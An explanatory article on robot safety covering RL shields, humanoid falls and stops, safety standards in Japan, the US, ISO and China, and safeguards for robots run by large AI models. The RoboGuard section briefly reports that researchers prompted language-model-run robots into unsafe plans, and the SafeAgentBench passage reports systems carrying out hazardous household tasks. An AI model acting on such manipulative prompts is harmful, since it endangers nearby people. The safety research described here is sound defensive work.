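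The resulting shield for the tank blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, a limit that comes from the calculation and isn't written in the rules. Once the valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds, during which as much as 6 litres can flow in and none out. Opening it at 93 litres could raise the level to 99, which is allowed, but opening it at 94 could raise the level to 100, which isn't.

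### A robot in a dead-end aisle

Suppose a robot works in a narrow aisle with cells numbered 1 to 5. The aisle is closed at cell 5, and cell 3 has a side bay where the robot can get out of the way. A person stands at the door, cell 0. Each turn, the robot stays put or moves one cell, and then the person stays put or walks one cell further in. The robot and the person must never be in the same cell.

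Working back from the collisions gives these lost positions, with the robot about to move:

- **Person at 4, robot at 5.** The robot has nowhere to go, and the person can walk into it this turn.
- **Person at 3, robot at 4 or 5.** The person is blocking the way to the bay.
- **Person at 2, robot at 4 or 5.** The robot has to pass through cell 3 to reach the bay, and the person can get there in the same turn as the robot or earlier.
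- **Person at 1, robot at 5.** The robot can move to 4, but the person can then move to 2, which is one of the lost positions above.

The list ends there. If the person is at 1 and the robot is at 4, the robot can move to 3 while the person walks to 2, and then enter the bay.

Suppose the robot is at cell 4 and the person is still at the door. If the robot enters cell 5, the person can step to cell 1, which puts the robot in a lost position. The shield therefore forbids cell 5, even though the robot and the person are four cells apart and a collision would be at least three turns away. The robot may wait at cell 4 or move to cell 3.

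A minimum distance would work badly here. A two-cell minimum, for example, would forbid a robot from being at cell 3 with a person at cell 2, even though the robot is safe there because it can enter the bay. It would also allow a robot to be at cell 5 with a person four cells away, where the robot is trapped.

### Blocking an action or correcting it

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. It can come before the learner and give it a list of safe actions to choose from. If the robot were at cell 4 and the person at the door, the list would be "stay" and "move to 3". The shield can also come after the learner, where it checks each action the learner chooses and replaces any that are unsafe.

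When a shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions, the learner chooses only from that list and otherwise learns as usual. A learning method that normally finds the best behaviour will still find the best behaviour the shield allows. But the method has to accept a list that changes from step to step. Some popular methods have versions that do, and others are hard to adapt.

Correction works with any learner, even one that has finished training. The difficulty is deciding which action to credit with the reward. If the learner chooses cell 5 but the shield sends the robot to cell 3, any point the robot earns there shouldn't count in favour of cell 5. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action the robot carried out.

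Alshiekh and colleagues considered two ways to score the rejected action as well. A penalty teaches the learner to avoid the action without the robot performing it, although the learner may still choose it sometimes. If the rejected action gets the same reward as its replacement, the learner may go on choosing it forever. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training. They also let the learner submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield took the first safe one. This interferes less with the learner's choices and lets it learn about several actions in one step.

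### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in simulation, and none took more than about two seconds to compute for the tasks where they give a time:

- A robot had to visit coloured areas of a 9 × 9 grid in order, without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. Only the learners without a shield ever had negative scores. One of these got a large penalty for unsafe actions and never reached the top score.
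- On a 15 × 9 grid, the robot also had to avoid another robot that circled the centre. The only learner to find the best route had a shield, submitted three ranked choices and got no penalties for rejected ones.
- A car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield, it was still crashing at the end of training. With one, it learned faster and never crashed.
- In the video game *Seaquest*, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out. The shield prevented every violation and made no difference to the learner's performance.
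- All the learners found the best way to run the water tank, but those with a shield found it much sooner.

A shield can speed up learning because the learner doesn't waste tries on crashes. In Carr and colleagues' maze of traps, a robot moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, the same random movement reached the exit after about 47 steps. But Alshiekh and colleagues built their grid shields from exact models of the grids, so those experiments can't show how well a shield works when its model is wrong.

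### Allowing a small risk

A shield that assumes the worst treats a one-in-a-million event like a likely one, and sometimes no action is completely safe. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced shields that work with probabilities. In the usual form, the shield calculates the risk of each action over the next h steps, assuming that the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards:

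risk_h(s, a) = sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × min over a′ of risk_(h−1)(s′, a′)

- s is the current state and a is the proposed action.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′.
- a′ is the robot's next action.

The shield blocks any action whose risk is above a chosen limit.

Suppose the person at the door of the aisle has a 10% chance of stepping inward each turn. If the robot enters cell 5 and then heads straight for the bay, they collide only if the person steps forward three turns in a row. The probability is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, so a shield with a 1% limit would let the robot in.

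A weakness of this method, Könighofer and colleagues point out, is that the shield judges each action separately and doesn't count the risks the robot has already taken. If the robot enters cell 5 a thousand times with someone at the door, the chance of at least one collision is about 63%. The result also depends heavily on the model. If people who take one step into the aisle always keep walking, the risk of a single visit is 10%, a hundred times higher.

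Still, allowing a little risk can help the learner. Könighofer and colleagues simulated a delivery drone flying among buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind would push it off course. Without a shield, the drone settled on the shortest and narrowest route. With a risk limit of zero, it flew all the way around the buildings and earned less reward. With limits of 3% and 5%, it flew between the buildings but slightly farther from the walls, and it learned faster than with no shield or a zero limit.

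### Looking ahead while the robot is running

Computing a whole shield in advance can take hours. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a method that computes only the part needed for the next decision, while the robot is carrying out the previous one. In tests on a two-player version of the game *Snake*, looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. The time grows exponentially with the number of steps, so looking almost 30 steps ahead could take minutes, which might still suit a factory robot whose tasks last that long. In 100 games, a learner with a shield won 96, and one without won 54.

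In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote 42 safety rules for 31 video games and found that the best available learning programs broke most of them. Their shield improved safety by running the game's own software a limited number of steps ahead.

No such software exists for the real world. In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021), the learner built a model of its surroundings from experience, and the shield used that model to simulate what would happen next. Such a shield is useless until the model has learned something, so in one task it stayed off at first and was fully on only after 30 episodes. A physical robot would have no protection during those first attempts.

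### From games to robot arms

Könighofer and colleagues describe the use of shields on robots and self-driving cars as recent and at an early stage. A robot arm moves smoothly instead of from cell to cell, so newer systems often check the geometry of its movements. *X-Safe* (2026) blocks unsafe arm movements and limits the probability of a collision, but only where the surroundings hardly move, so it doesn't cover a person walking past.

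*CarryOn* (2026) puts a shield, in the broad sense, around large AI models that control robots. In simulated tabletop tasks, one model trained on 19,664 demonstrations of safe movement still broke the safety rules in 52.6% of its attempts. With a second model, violations fell from 42.0% under an earlier safety method to 17.2% under the new shield, and with a third, from 44.8% to 26.1%. The researchers also tested the shield on a physical robot that had learned to move a carrot without obstacles, this time with an obstacle in its path.

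These shields help, but a robot that breaks a safety rule in one out of six attempts isn't ready to work unguarded beside people. The figures are also a different kind of evidence from a proof. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates formal guarantees from statistical evidence and test results, and finds that formal support is weak for long jobs in which a robot touches many things.

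### When the model is wrong

A shield's guarantee, like the proof behind any safety filter, is only as reliable as its model. In the model of the aisle, people walk one cell a turn, so the shield lets the robot wait at cell 4 while someone is at the door. If that person jogs two cells in one turn, to cell 2, the robot is trapped.

Carr and colleagues prove that a shield enforcing rules about what to avoid is still safe if its model includes events that can never happen, as long as the model also includes every event that can. An engineer who isn't sure whether people jog in the aisle can therefore add jogging to the model. The shield will be safe whether or not people jog there, but it will forbid more actions.

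The same goes for sensors that report late. In *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a simulated robot collected treasure in a grid with dead ends while avoiding a child. As reports of the child's position were delayed longer, the shield kept the robot further away, and the robot's score fell from about 50 to 30. If reports came one turn late, the robot in the aisle could no longer wait at cell 4, because a person who seemed to be at the door might already be at cell 1.

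Some shields update their models while the robot is running. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes a shield that adapts when a simulated robot starts to handle differently without warning. This should help when worn brakes or a heavy load change how a robot moves.

### Shields that forbid too much

Adding every possible danger to the model can leave few actions the robot is allowed to take. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports a test on a simulated hopping robot in which the shield intervened at every step. The robot stayed perfectly safe, but the backup controller chose all its actions. In a pole-balancing task, the shielded learner scored about 31 and was always safe, while a learner that relied on penalties scored 171 but was safe only 81% of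 the time.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if the model allows some course of events in which that action leads to a violation. If the shield is too strict, it needs a more precise model or better information. In the aisle, a sensor that shows nobody is at the door would let the robot use cell 5, as long as anyone coming in has to spend a turn in the doorway first. The robot could then leave as soon as someone appeared and reach the bay in time.

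### Learners that depend on their shield

Safety engineers once worried that fences would make workers careless, and shields can have a similar effect on learners. The *Snake* researchers trained four versions of a learner and had each play 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
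| Strict shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| Loose shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 741 | 925 |

The learners trained with a shield did much worse once it was removed. They had never experienced the collisions it prevented, and penalties for blocked actions only partly made up for that. With a shield on, all four learners did about equally well.

Carr and colleagues found that switching the shield off gradually works much better than removing it all at once. They trained learners on six tasks for 5,000 episodes each and counted the violations, averaged over the tasks:

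| Shield | During training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

As the shield fades, the learner occasionally takes a forbidden action and gets the penalty. That is acceptable when a violation is merely unfortunate, as in the case Carr and colleagues consider. On a robot near people, each of the 27 violations might be a collision, so the shield should stay on.

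### Somebody has to write the rule

A shield enforces only the rules it has, and the right rule can change from one job to the next. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) describes a physical robot arm that did three jobs close to people. When it sorted blocks beside someone, the rule allowed no collisions. When it took a block from a person's hand, the rule limited the energy of the contact. When it fed someone with a fork, the rule had to allow contact for feeding to be possible, but the energy limit was far lower because the fork touches the head.

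Software can learn some rules from experience. The method in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) is meant to keep a robot from ever repeating a mistake, but the robot has to make each mistake once. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not when the mistake is hitting a person.

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs a model. They argue that this is unavoidable, because without a model there is no way to tell which actions are safe. They consider the effort worthwhile. Rules about what must never happen are often much shorter than a description of the whole job, as the three rules for the traffic lights show. Such rules are harder to write for a robot that takes spoken instructions, because its owner can ask for a job the engineers never thought of.

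## Humanoids and robots run by large AI models

A humanoid run by a large AI model combines two safety problems. An arm bolted to the floor can stop when a command looks dangerous, but a two-legged robot can fall over while standing still. A robot that acts on spoken instructions can also hurt someone without bumping into anything, for example by handing a toddler a pair of scissors.

### Why cutting the power isn't enough

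When a fixed arm loses power, its brakes lock the joints and the arm stays where it is. A humanoid may still topple with every joint locked, as Prather and Keller (2025) point out in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, written with colleagues in a study group of the engineering association IEEE. They found that the specialised robot safety standards rest on an unwritten assumption that the robot's base is either fixed or can't tip over by itself.

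The humanoids now on offer are on average 163 cm tall and weigh 66 kg, according to the same study. For a rough idea of what a fall involves, suppose such a robot is a rigid pole that starts to topple from a lean of 5°.

- It hits the floor after about 1.2 s.
- Its top is then moving at about 6.9 m/s, more than four times the working speed of the example arm.
- It has about 525 joules of energy. The filter that Thumm and colleagues tested on a Schunk arm let it touch a free hand with no more than 0.375 joules.

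A person walking towards the robot covers 1.9 m in those 1.2 s. To stay clear of the fall, they would have to be about 3.6 m from the robot's feet when it starts to topple, whereas the example arm needs a separation of 1.02 m at full speed. A real robot bends as it falls, so it may land closer and more softly than a pole. But nearly all current models have a shell of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic, and Prather and Keller warn that a collapsing robot could trap a small child or a pet underneath.

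### What a controlled stop has to do

Engineers classify stops by what happens to the robot's power. A Category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A Category 1 stop uses the robot's own power to bring it to rest, then cuts the power. A Category 2 stop brings the robot to rest and leaves the power on.

A Category 0 stop may make a balancing robot fall. A Category 2 stop keeps it upright only if its balance controller still works. The robot therefore needs a Category 1 stop that ends in a pose it can hold without power, such as kneeling or sitting.

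A walking robot can't just freeze on the way to that pose, because its body would carry on past its feet. It has to put a foot far enough ahead to catch itself. In a simplified model that Jerry Pratt and colleagues described in 2006, the body is a single weight at a constant height, and the foot has to land this far in front of it:

x = v × √(z/g)

Here v is the walking speed, z is the height of the robot's center of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². For a robot that walks at 1 m/s with its center of mass 0.9 m above the floor, x is 0.30 m.

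The robot must take this step quickly because its body keeps tipping forward while the foot is in the air. Suppose the body is directly above the standing foot when the stop signal arrives. If the other foot could land instantly, it would have to land 0.30 m ahead of the standing one. That distance doubles to 0.60 m after 0.21 s and reaches 1.2 m after 0.42 s, which is probably too far for a robot of this size. So a humanoid can leave its safe set if it reacts a few tenths of a second late, or if someone is standing where its foot needs to go.

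Prather and Keller note that most safety standards don't allow a stop to create new hazards. But a humanoid may have to step, recoil or swing an arm to keep its balance as it stops, and any of those movements could hit someone. They conclude that standards for particular workplaces will have to specify which movement is least harmful.

The reliability of a balance controller is also hard to measure. For the most important safety functions of an industrial robot, ISO's standard generally requires a reliability grade called Performance Level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. This grade suits a gate switch, which either opens the circuit or doesn't. But whether a robot recovers from a stumble depends on its speed, its load and the floor, and it can fall even when every component works. In 2025, Prather and Keller found no standard test for this ability. They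 suggest borrowing methods from self-driving cars, where engineers also look for situations that a fault-free system can't handle.

### How one company learned to stop its robot

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the American company developed safety systems for its humanoid robot, Digit. Even the third generation of Digit started out with only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over if it lost contact with the controller.

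Agility next put a safety controller inside the robot. It runs on its own small industrial computer and can intervene if the main software has a bug or makes a bad decision. The Simplex architecture divides the work in much the same way. The company also added a Category 1 stop, which works even if communication fails, and a control pendant for the customer's staff.

None of this was enough to let people work next to Digit. Agility says that every humanoid it has sent to customers works behind physical barriers when its movement or balance poses a risk. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that one group of them works inside a Plexiglas cage at a car parts factory, according to Humanoid Guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*. A humanoid may therefore have the same protection as a welding robot from the 1980s. The barrier also has to allow for falls, which in effect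 extend the robot's working envelope by its own height in every direction.

Agility is now trying to do without the barrier. In September 2026 it unveiled a humanoid for work close to people, as Claims Journal reported in *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*. Kneeling reduces the distance it can fall.

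The robot still has to detect the person, and Agility's plan for its fifth-generation humanoid was to do this with AI software on an onboard computer from the chipmaker NVIDIA. NVIDIA is helping to write ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification on the use of AI in safety functions, and wants makers to measure how often such software fails and why. It also wants them to keep checking the software once the robot is in use, because conditions change.

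Keeping a distance also limits what a humanoid can do. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* quotes an objection from inside the industry that a humanoid is useful because it touches things, so a rule against touching anything defeats the purpose. Prather and Keller expect future robots to help elderly people out of bed, but the existing rules for collaborative robots don't cover holding a person.

### Standards for robots that balance

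No finished international standard covers this kind of robot. BSI, the British standards body, explains why existing standards don't fully cover balancing robots in factories. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover factories.

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, should fill much of this gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. By mid-2026 it was a committee draft, which is a text by experts that is out for comment. National standards bodies normally still have to vote before ISO publishes it. In September, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarised a trade-magazine guide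 that found no publication date for the standard. The guide covered five ISO documents relevant to humanoids and legged robots. None had been published, though a new edition of the service-robot standard, ISO 13482, was close to final approval.

ISO 25785-1 applies only to workplaces that keep the public out or restrict their access, so it won't cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction a person fully controls, and jobs with dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. A second part, still to come, will deal with fitting the robots into a workplace, which is where many of the hazards of robot arms turned out to arise.

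Tech Briefs reports that people from Boston Dynamics and Agility are among the leaders of the American delegation. Manufacturers usually help write the standards for their own machines, and here they have most of the practical experience. They also have an interest in rules their robots can meet.

The delay matters to buyers. According to AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026), companies using humanoids currently bear the risk of injury and damage from falls, and the lack of standards is among the barriers to adoption they mention most. Research may not fill the gap soon, because most of the 121 studies reviewed in Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) dealt with physical safety, and fewer with standards or cybersecurity.

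China is moving faster, at least by number of documents. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, as Xinhua reported in *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). By October, regulators had approved six national standards, including one on how humanoids perceive their surroundings, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). The perception standard is voluntary, as its GB/T code indicates.

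In December the ministry went further and asked for comments on proposals to write nine mandatory standards, including ones on mechanical and electrical safety. The proposals don't yet contain limits on force or rules for stopping. The state news agency gave details of only one, on ethics. Zhou and Zhang (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that it would require a robot to keep reminding people that it is a robot, to get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact, and to have a single control that switches off its emotional behaviour. It would also ban designs that encourage emotional dependence. None of the international standards described above is mainly about this kind of harm.

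### From instructions to movements

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and produces movements. Unlike a conventional robot program, it contains no positions or conditions that an engineer wrote.

Google DeepMind introduced the term in 2023 with RT-2, a model trained first on images and text from the web, then on recordings of robots doing tasks. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, so the researchers turned movements into tokens too. Each action was a short string of numbers for the change in the hand's position, its rotation and how far to close the gripper, and each number had 256 possible values. If the hand can move up to 10 cm either way along an axis, each step is a little under 1 mm.

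RT-2 could use what it had learned from the web to control a robot. When researchers asked it for something that could serve as a hammer, it chose a rock, though it had not learned this from robot recordings. In tests with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier model without web training.

RT-2 was also slow, because its largest version produced only one to three commands a second. At 1.5 m/s, the example arm would travel at least half a metre between commands. Later systems split the work. In Helix, which the American company Figure announced in 2025 for its humanoids, a large model interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second, and a much smaller one sets the movements 200 times a second.

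A safety filter can keep a robot from hitting things when a large AI model controls it, as the filter on the Unitree G1 did when a remote operator was in control. But the robot can also cause harm in other ways.

### Hazards that depend on what things are

Suppose the example arm carries a cup past a child at 0.25 m/s. The separation rule requires a distance of 27 cm, and the filter would enforce it whether the cup held cold or boiling water. The filter would also let the robot leave the cup at the edge of a low table, where the child can pull it over, as long as no part of the robot came too close to anyone.

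Engineers call this a semantic hazard, because it depends on what the objects are and what people might do with them. In a factory cell, someone can assess every part and tool beforehand. In a kitchen, a rule about sharp objects would have to cover knives, broken glass and the lid of an open tin, but still let the robot chop vegetables.

Large AI models are good at this sort of everyday knowledge, so most of the proposed protections use one. Kim and colleagues sort these protections by when they act: while the robot is planning, while the model is producing movements, or while the robot is carrying them out. They also warn that a robot can complete a task unsafely, for example by doing something dangerous on the way to delivering the cup.

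### Written rules that a language model checks

The simplest approach is to write the rules in ordinary language and have a language model apply them. In the AutoRT project, Google DeepMind's office robots had a list of such rules, which the researchers called a constitution. Under these rules, the robots had to reject tasks that involved people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances.

Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at the same company took this further in 2025, in *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. A model reads a description or picture of a situation, a proposed action and a list of rules, called a constitution, and judges whether the action is acceptable. The researchers also had a model write rules from examples of things going wrong, then amend those that were too blunt. They used their own test, ASIMOV, which draws partly on hospital injury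 reports. With the best generated constitution, the model's judgements matched people's in 84.3% of cases, a better result than with rules written by people or with no rules.

So the checker still disagreed with people in about one case in six. The test concentrates on awkward situations, and a robot that mostly folds towels would meet fewer of them. But the method doesn't guarantee a correct answer in any particular case. If similar models write and check the plan, both may make the same mistake.

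### Rules translated into logic

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), by Zachary Ravichandran, Alexander Robey and colleagues, presented RoboGuard, which restores part of the proof. RoboGuard is for robots in which a language model writes a plan as a list of steps, such as "go to the kitchen" and "pick up the knife", and ordinary software carries out each one.

RoboGuard works in two stages. A separate language model receives general safety rules and the robot's map of its surroundings, which lists the rooms, objects and people it has found. It turns the rules into temporal logic for that particular place. If the map shows a child in the playroom, for instance, a rule about keeping sharp things away from children might become

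G(carrying knife → not in playroom)

which means that whenever the robot is carrying the knife, it isn't in the playroom. Conventional software then compares the plan with these formulas, much as a shield compares an action with its rules. If the plan breaks one, the software looks for the closest plan that breaks none.

Because the stages are separate, the model that writes the formulas doesn't receive the user's request, so a misleading request can't directly influence it. This matters because researchers have repeatedly prompted robots run by language models to act unsafely. In simulated and physical tests under such attacks, the robots carried out less than 2.5% of unsafe plans, down from 92%, and did about as well as before on harmless tasks.

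The second stage guarantees that any plan it passes satisfies every formula, but only the test results support the first stage. If the map leaves out the child, or the language model writes the wrong formula, the software can approve a dangerous plan. The check also covers only what the plan mentions, so "Carry the cup to the table" can satisfy every formula even if the arm swings hot tea over someone's head.

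RoboGuard is hard to apply to a vision-language-action model, because such a model may turn images directly into movements without producing a list of steps for RoboGuard to check.

### Training the model to avoid harm

Another option is to change the model itself. In *SafeVLA* (2025), Borong Zhang, Yuhao Zhang and colleagues first searched simulated homes for situations that led a vision-language-action model to behave dangerously, such as tight corners, groups of fragile objects and dangerous equipment. They then trained the model further by reinforcement learning, using the usual reward for doing the job and a separate score that rose whenever the robot did something unsafe.

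Instead of subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward, *SafeVLA* sets a limit on the cost. The training looks for the behaviour that maximises

R − λ(C − b)

where R is the average reward, C is the average cost and b is the limit. The weight λ isn't fixed. It goes up while the cost is above the limit and comes down again once the cost is below it, so nobody has to guess the right penalty beforehand.

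In simulated tests, the model's total safety cost was about 84% lower than with the best earlier method, and it completed slightly more of its tasks. The improvement held when the researchers changed the surroundings.

Even in theory, the limit applies only to an average. If b allows 0.1 collisions per job, a robot that has one collision in every ten jobs stays within the limit. After training, nothing checks individual movements. Kim and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to April 2026, list the limited evidence for safety at this stage among the main gaps in the field.

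### Filters that learn what to avoid

Some failures are easy to recognise in a picture but very hard to write as a formula. Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Andrea Bajcsy (2025) gave the example of spilling a bag of sweets. A formula for this would have to describe how the bag folds and how every sweet moves.

The method, called a latent safety filter, starts with recordings of a robot succeeding, failing and moving at random. A neural network trained on these recordings compresses each camera image into a list of numbers and predicts how the numbers will change if the robot makes a given movement. People label some images as failures. The software then does a version of reachability analysis on the compressed images instead of on positions and speeds.

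The filter takes in the current camera image and the proposed movement, and replaces the movement if it predicts that a failure would become unavoidable. On a real Franka arm, it helped prevent spills and kept the arm from knocking over objects in a cluttered space, whether a person or a learned controller was steering.

The prediction, the recognition of failures and the backward calculation are all learned approximations, so the filter's safety is supported by tests, not by a proof. In follow-up work the same year, Bajcsy's group found that such filters can rate unfamiliar situations as safe with unwarranted confidence. The group added an estimate of the prediction's uncertainty and had the filter steer the robot away from situations unlike its training data.

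Lukas Brunke and colleagues relied more on mathematics in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024). Their software builds a labelled 3D map from camera images, and a language model lists dangerous combinations, such as holding a cup of water above a laptop. Each combination becomes a forbidden region or a limit on how the arm may tilt or move. A control barrier function then enforces these restrictions, just as it would keep the arm a set distance from a post.

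This is probably the most promising of the designs for the cup of boiling water, because it combines everyday knowledge with the arm's actual path. The usual proof for a barrier function applies if the map and the list are right, but it doesn't guarantee the laptop's safety if the camera software labels the laptop as a tray.

### How well the models recognise danger

All of these methods depend on how well a model recognises physical danger, and several benchmarks now try to measure that.

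- *SafeAgentBench*, by Sheng Yin and colleagues, has 750 household tasks in a simulator, many of them hazardous. The most cautious of nine systems refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions. Changing the language model inside a system made little difference.
- *IS-Bench* (2025) has 161 household scenes and checks whether the robot takes precautions at the right moment, which a list of forbidden tasks can't capture. Leading models often failed to. Telling them to think about safety first helped, but they then completed fewer tasks.
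- A second version of ASIMOV (2025) adds realistic images and videos of situations as they turn dangerous. It asks, for example, whether a box is too heavy to lift, and when somebody ought to step in.

These results come from models of 2024 and 2025, and general-purpose models have improved greatly since then, so the scores are a poor guide to what a robot with a current model would do. The problem may remain, however, because the systems tested in *SafeAgentBench* were already good at planning dangerous tasks and went ahead with them. Refusal rates also don't measure how often robots injure people, since a robot that refuses every dangerous request can still knock over a kettle by accident.

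### Where a proof still applies

| Protection | What has a proof | What rests on tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance filter on a fixed arm | The arm avoids the obstacles in its model | Sensors and brakes |
| Distance filter on a humanoid | The same, if the robot can always reach a stable pose | Balance and recovery, as well as sensors |
| Written rules and a language model | Nothing | Every judgement |
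| RoboGuard | The plan satisfies the formulas | The map, the formulas and the movements within each step |
| *SafeVLA* | Nothing about a single movement | The model's behaviour |
| Latent safety filter | Nothing once the parts are learned | Prediction, recognition of failures and choice of escape |
| Barrier function with a labelled map | The arm stays within the limits it receives | The labels and the list of dangers |

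The proofs for humanoids and AI-run robots therefore cover geometry and logic. Tests measure how well the robots recognise a child, a knife or boiling water and, for now, how well they stay upright.

Testing could in principle show that a model is as reliable as an ordinary safety circuit, but it would take a great deal of testing. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, a company would need about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. A thousand robots running day and night would take about four months to accumulate those hours. After a significant change to the model, the company would have to argue that the old hours still counted or start again.

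## What drove each change: accidents, cost or new kinds of robot

The usual account of robot safety is that each protection was introduced because the previous one had failed. In this account, programmers got stop buttons because fences didn't protect people working inside them, and engineers later moved safety into software because people reacted too slowly. Standards and laws are a good test of this account because they are dated and their authors often gave reasons. But they show only when a protection became expected or compulsory, which may be long after someone invented it.

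### Japan's rules of 1983

Japan had no rules specific to robots when a robot accident killed Kenji Urada in July 1981. Fujimori's paper on the country's special rules for industrial robots, *産業用ロボットの特別規制について*, describes what followed. A national survey by the labour ministry in 1982 found six robot accidents from the previous year, including Urada's. In five, the robot's arm had touched the worker. The general rules for machinery weren't enough to prevent such accidents, so the ministry added four articles on robots in June 1983.

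Under one article, employers had to put up a fence or take an equivalent measure wherever contact with a running robot could injure someone. Others covered people who teach or inspect a robot within its reach. For teaching, employers had to set rules on working speed and on signals between colleagues, and give the worker or a supervisor a way to stop the robot. In *Labor Law*, a review of that year's legislation, Nakayama, Matsuo and Saito link the change to a growing number of accidents and complain that it came "belatedly".

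The fence rule and the rules for working inside the fence came in the same ordinance. Japan didn't try fences first and then discover that they weren't enough. The ministry's guidance from the same month also accepted several alternatives to a fence:

- light beams, ultrasonic sensors or pressure mats
- a rope or chain with a warning sign, if the employer also told the workers about it
- a person posted to keep others out
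- a television monitor, together with a way to stop the robot when someone came near.

The ministry exempted robots whose motors had a rated output of 80 watts or less because it considered them unlikely to endanger anyone. So in 1983, one country's rules already included barriers, human supervision, automatic stops and a crude form of power limiting.

### How Japan relaxed them

In December 2013 the ministry left the fence article as it was but issued a new interpretation of it. According to the ministry's leaflet for employers (2013), people could now work beside a robot of more than 80 watts if the employer's risk assessment showed that no danger remained, or if the robot met ISO's 2011 standards and there were documents to prove it. The ministry's stated reason was that nobody had been sure whether the old rules allowed shared work.

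Saito, Hoshi and colleagues (2015), in *Global harmonization of safety regulations for the use of industrial robots*, give two more reasons. Japan's rules no longer matched ISO's, and companies wanted the change. In a 2011 survey of 36 robot manufacturers and 14 users, 42% hoped that the government would permit shared work. (Fewer than half of the companies contacted had replied, and those that did may have been the most interested.)

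Kawasaki, at whose plant Urada died, was one of the companies in favour. In its *e-News* (2013), Kawasaki Robotics welcomed a proposal by the government's regulatory reform office and hoped it would soon make factories more efficient. It told customers that robots above 80 watts had to stand behind a fence, which overstated the rule, since the 1983 guidance allowed sensors and mats instead. But those alternatives either kept people away or stopped the robot, so they did not clearly let a person work beside a moving arm.

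Accidents also influenced the relaxation. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012), in *Proposal of Revision of Regulations Based on Labour Accident Analysis*, found that people most often got hurt after entering a robot's working area for maintenance or inspection. In the 2011 survey, 44% of the manufacturers and 36% of the users didn't collect information on accidents. A company that doesn't know how people get hurt can't easily judge whether a robot needs a fence. Saito and colleagues therefore proposed that companies document their risk assessments, and the ministry adopted a modified version of the idea.

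### The American and international standards

The United States has never had a federal regulation specifically for robots. OSHA's *Robotics* lists the American robot standard, R15.06, as guidance, along with general regulations on machine guards and lockout, which employers must follow. The first edition of R15.06 appeared in 1986. Sanderson and colleagues cite a draft from 1984, so the Michigan death in July of that year probably didn't prompt the standard. When OSHA recommended R15.06 to its inspectors in 1987, it listed ten accidents but mainly argued that robot use was growing fast and injuries might grow with it.

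Germany had a guideline by July 1987, which the European version of ISO 10218 later replaced, according to DIN's *Manipulating industrial robots; safety* (1993). The table shows how ISO 10218 has changed. The reasons for the 1992 edition come from its introduction, and the rest from Saito and colleagues and from Hartmann and colleagues.

| Edition | Main change | Reasons given |
| --- | --- | --- |
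| 1992 | People stay out while the robot runs automatically; special rules for work inside | Robots have particular hazards, which vary with the installation |
| 2006 | Risk assessment; first definition of collaborative operation | ISO had published general standards on machine safety |
| 2011 | A new part on installing robots; a list of measures for collaborative operation | Rapid advances in automation |
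| 2025 | Most of the guidance on contact with people; cybersecurity | Collaborative applications, networked robots and more safety software |

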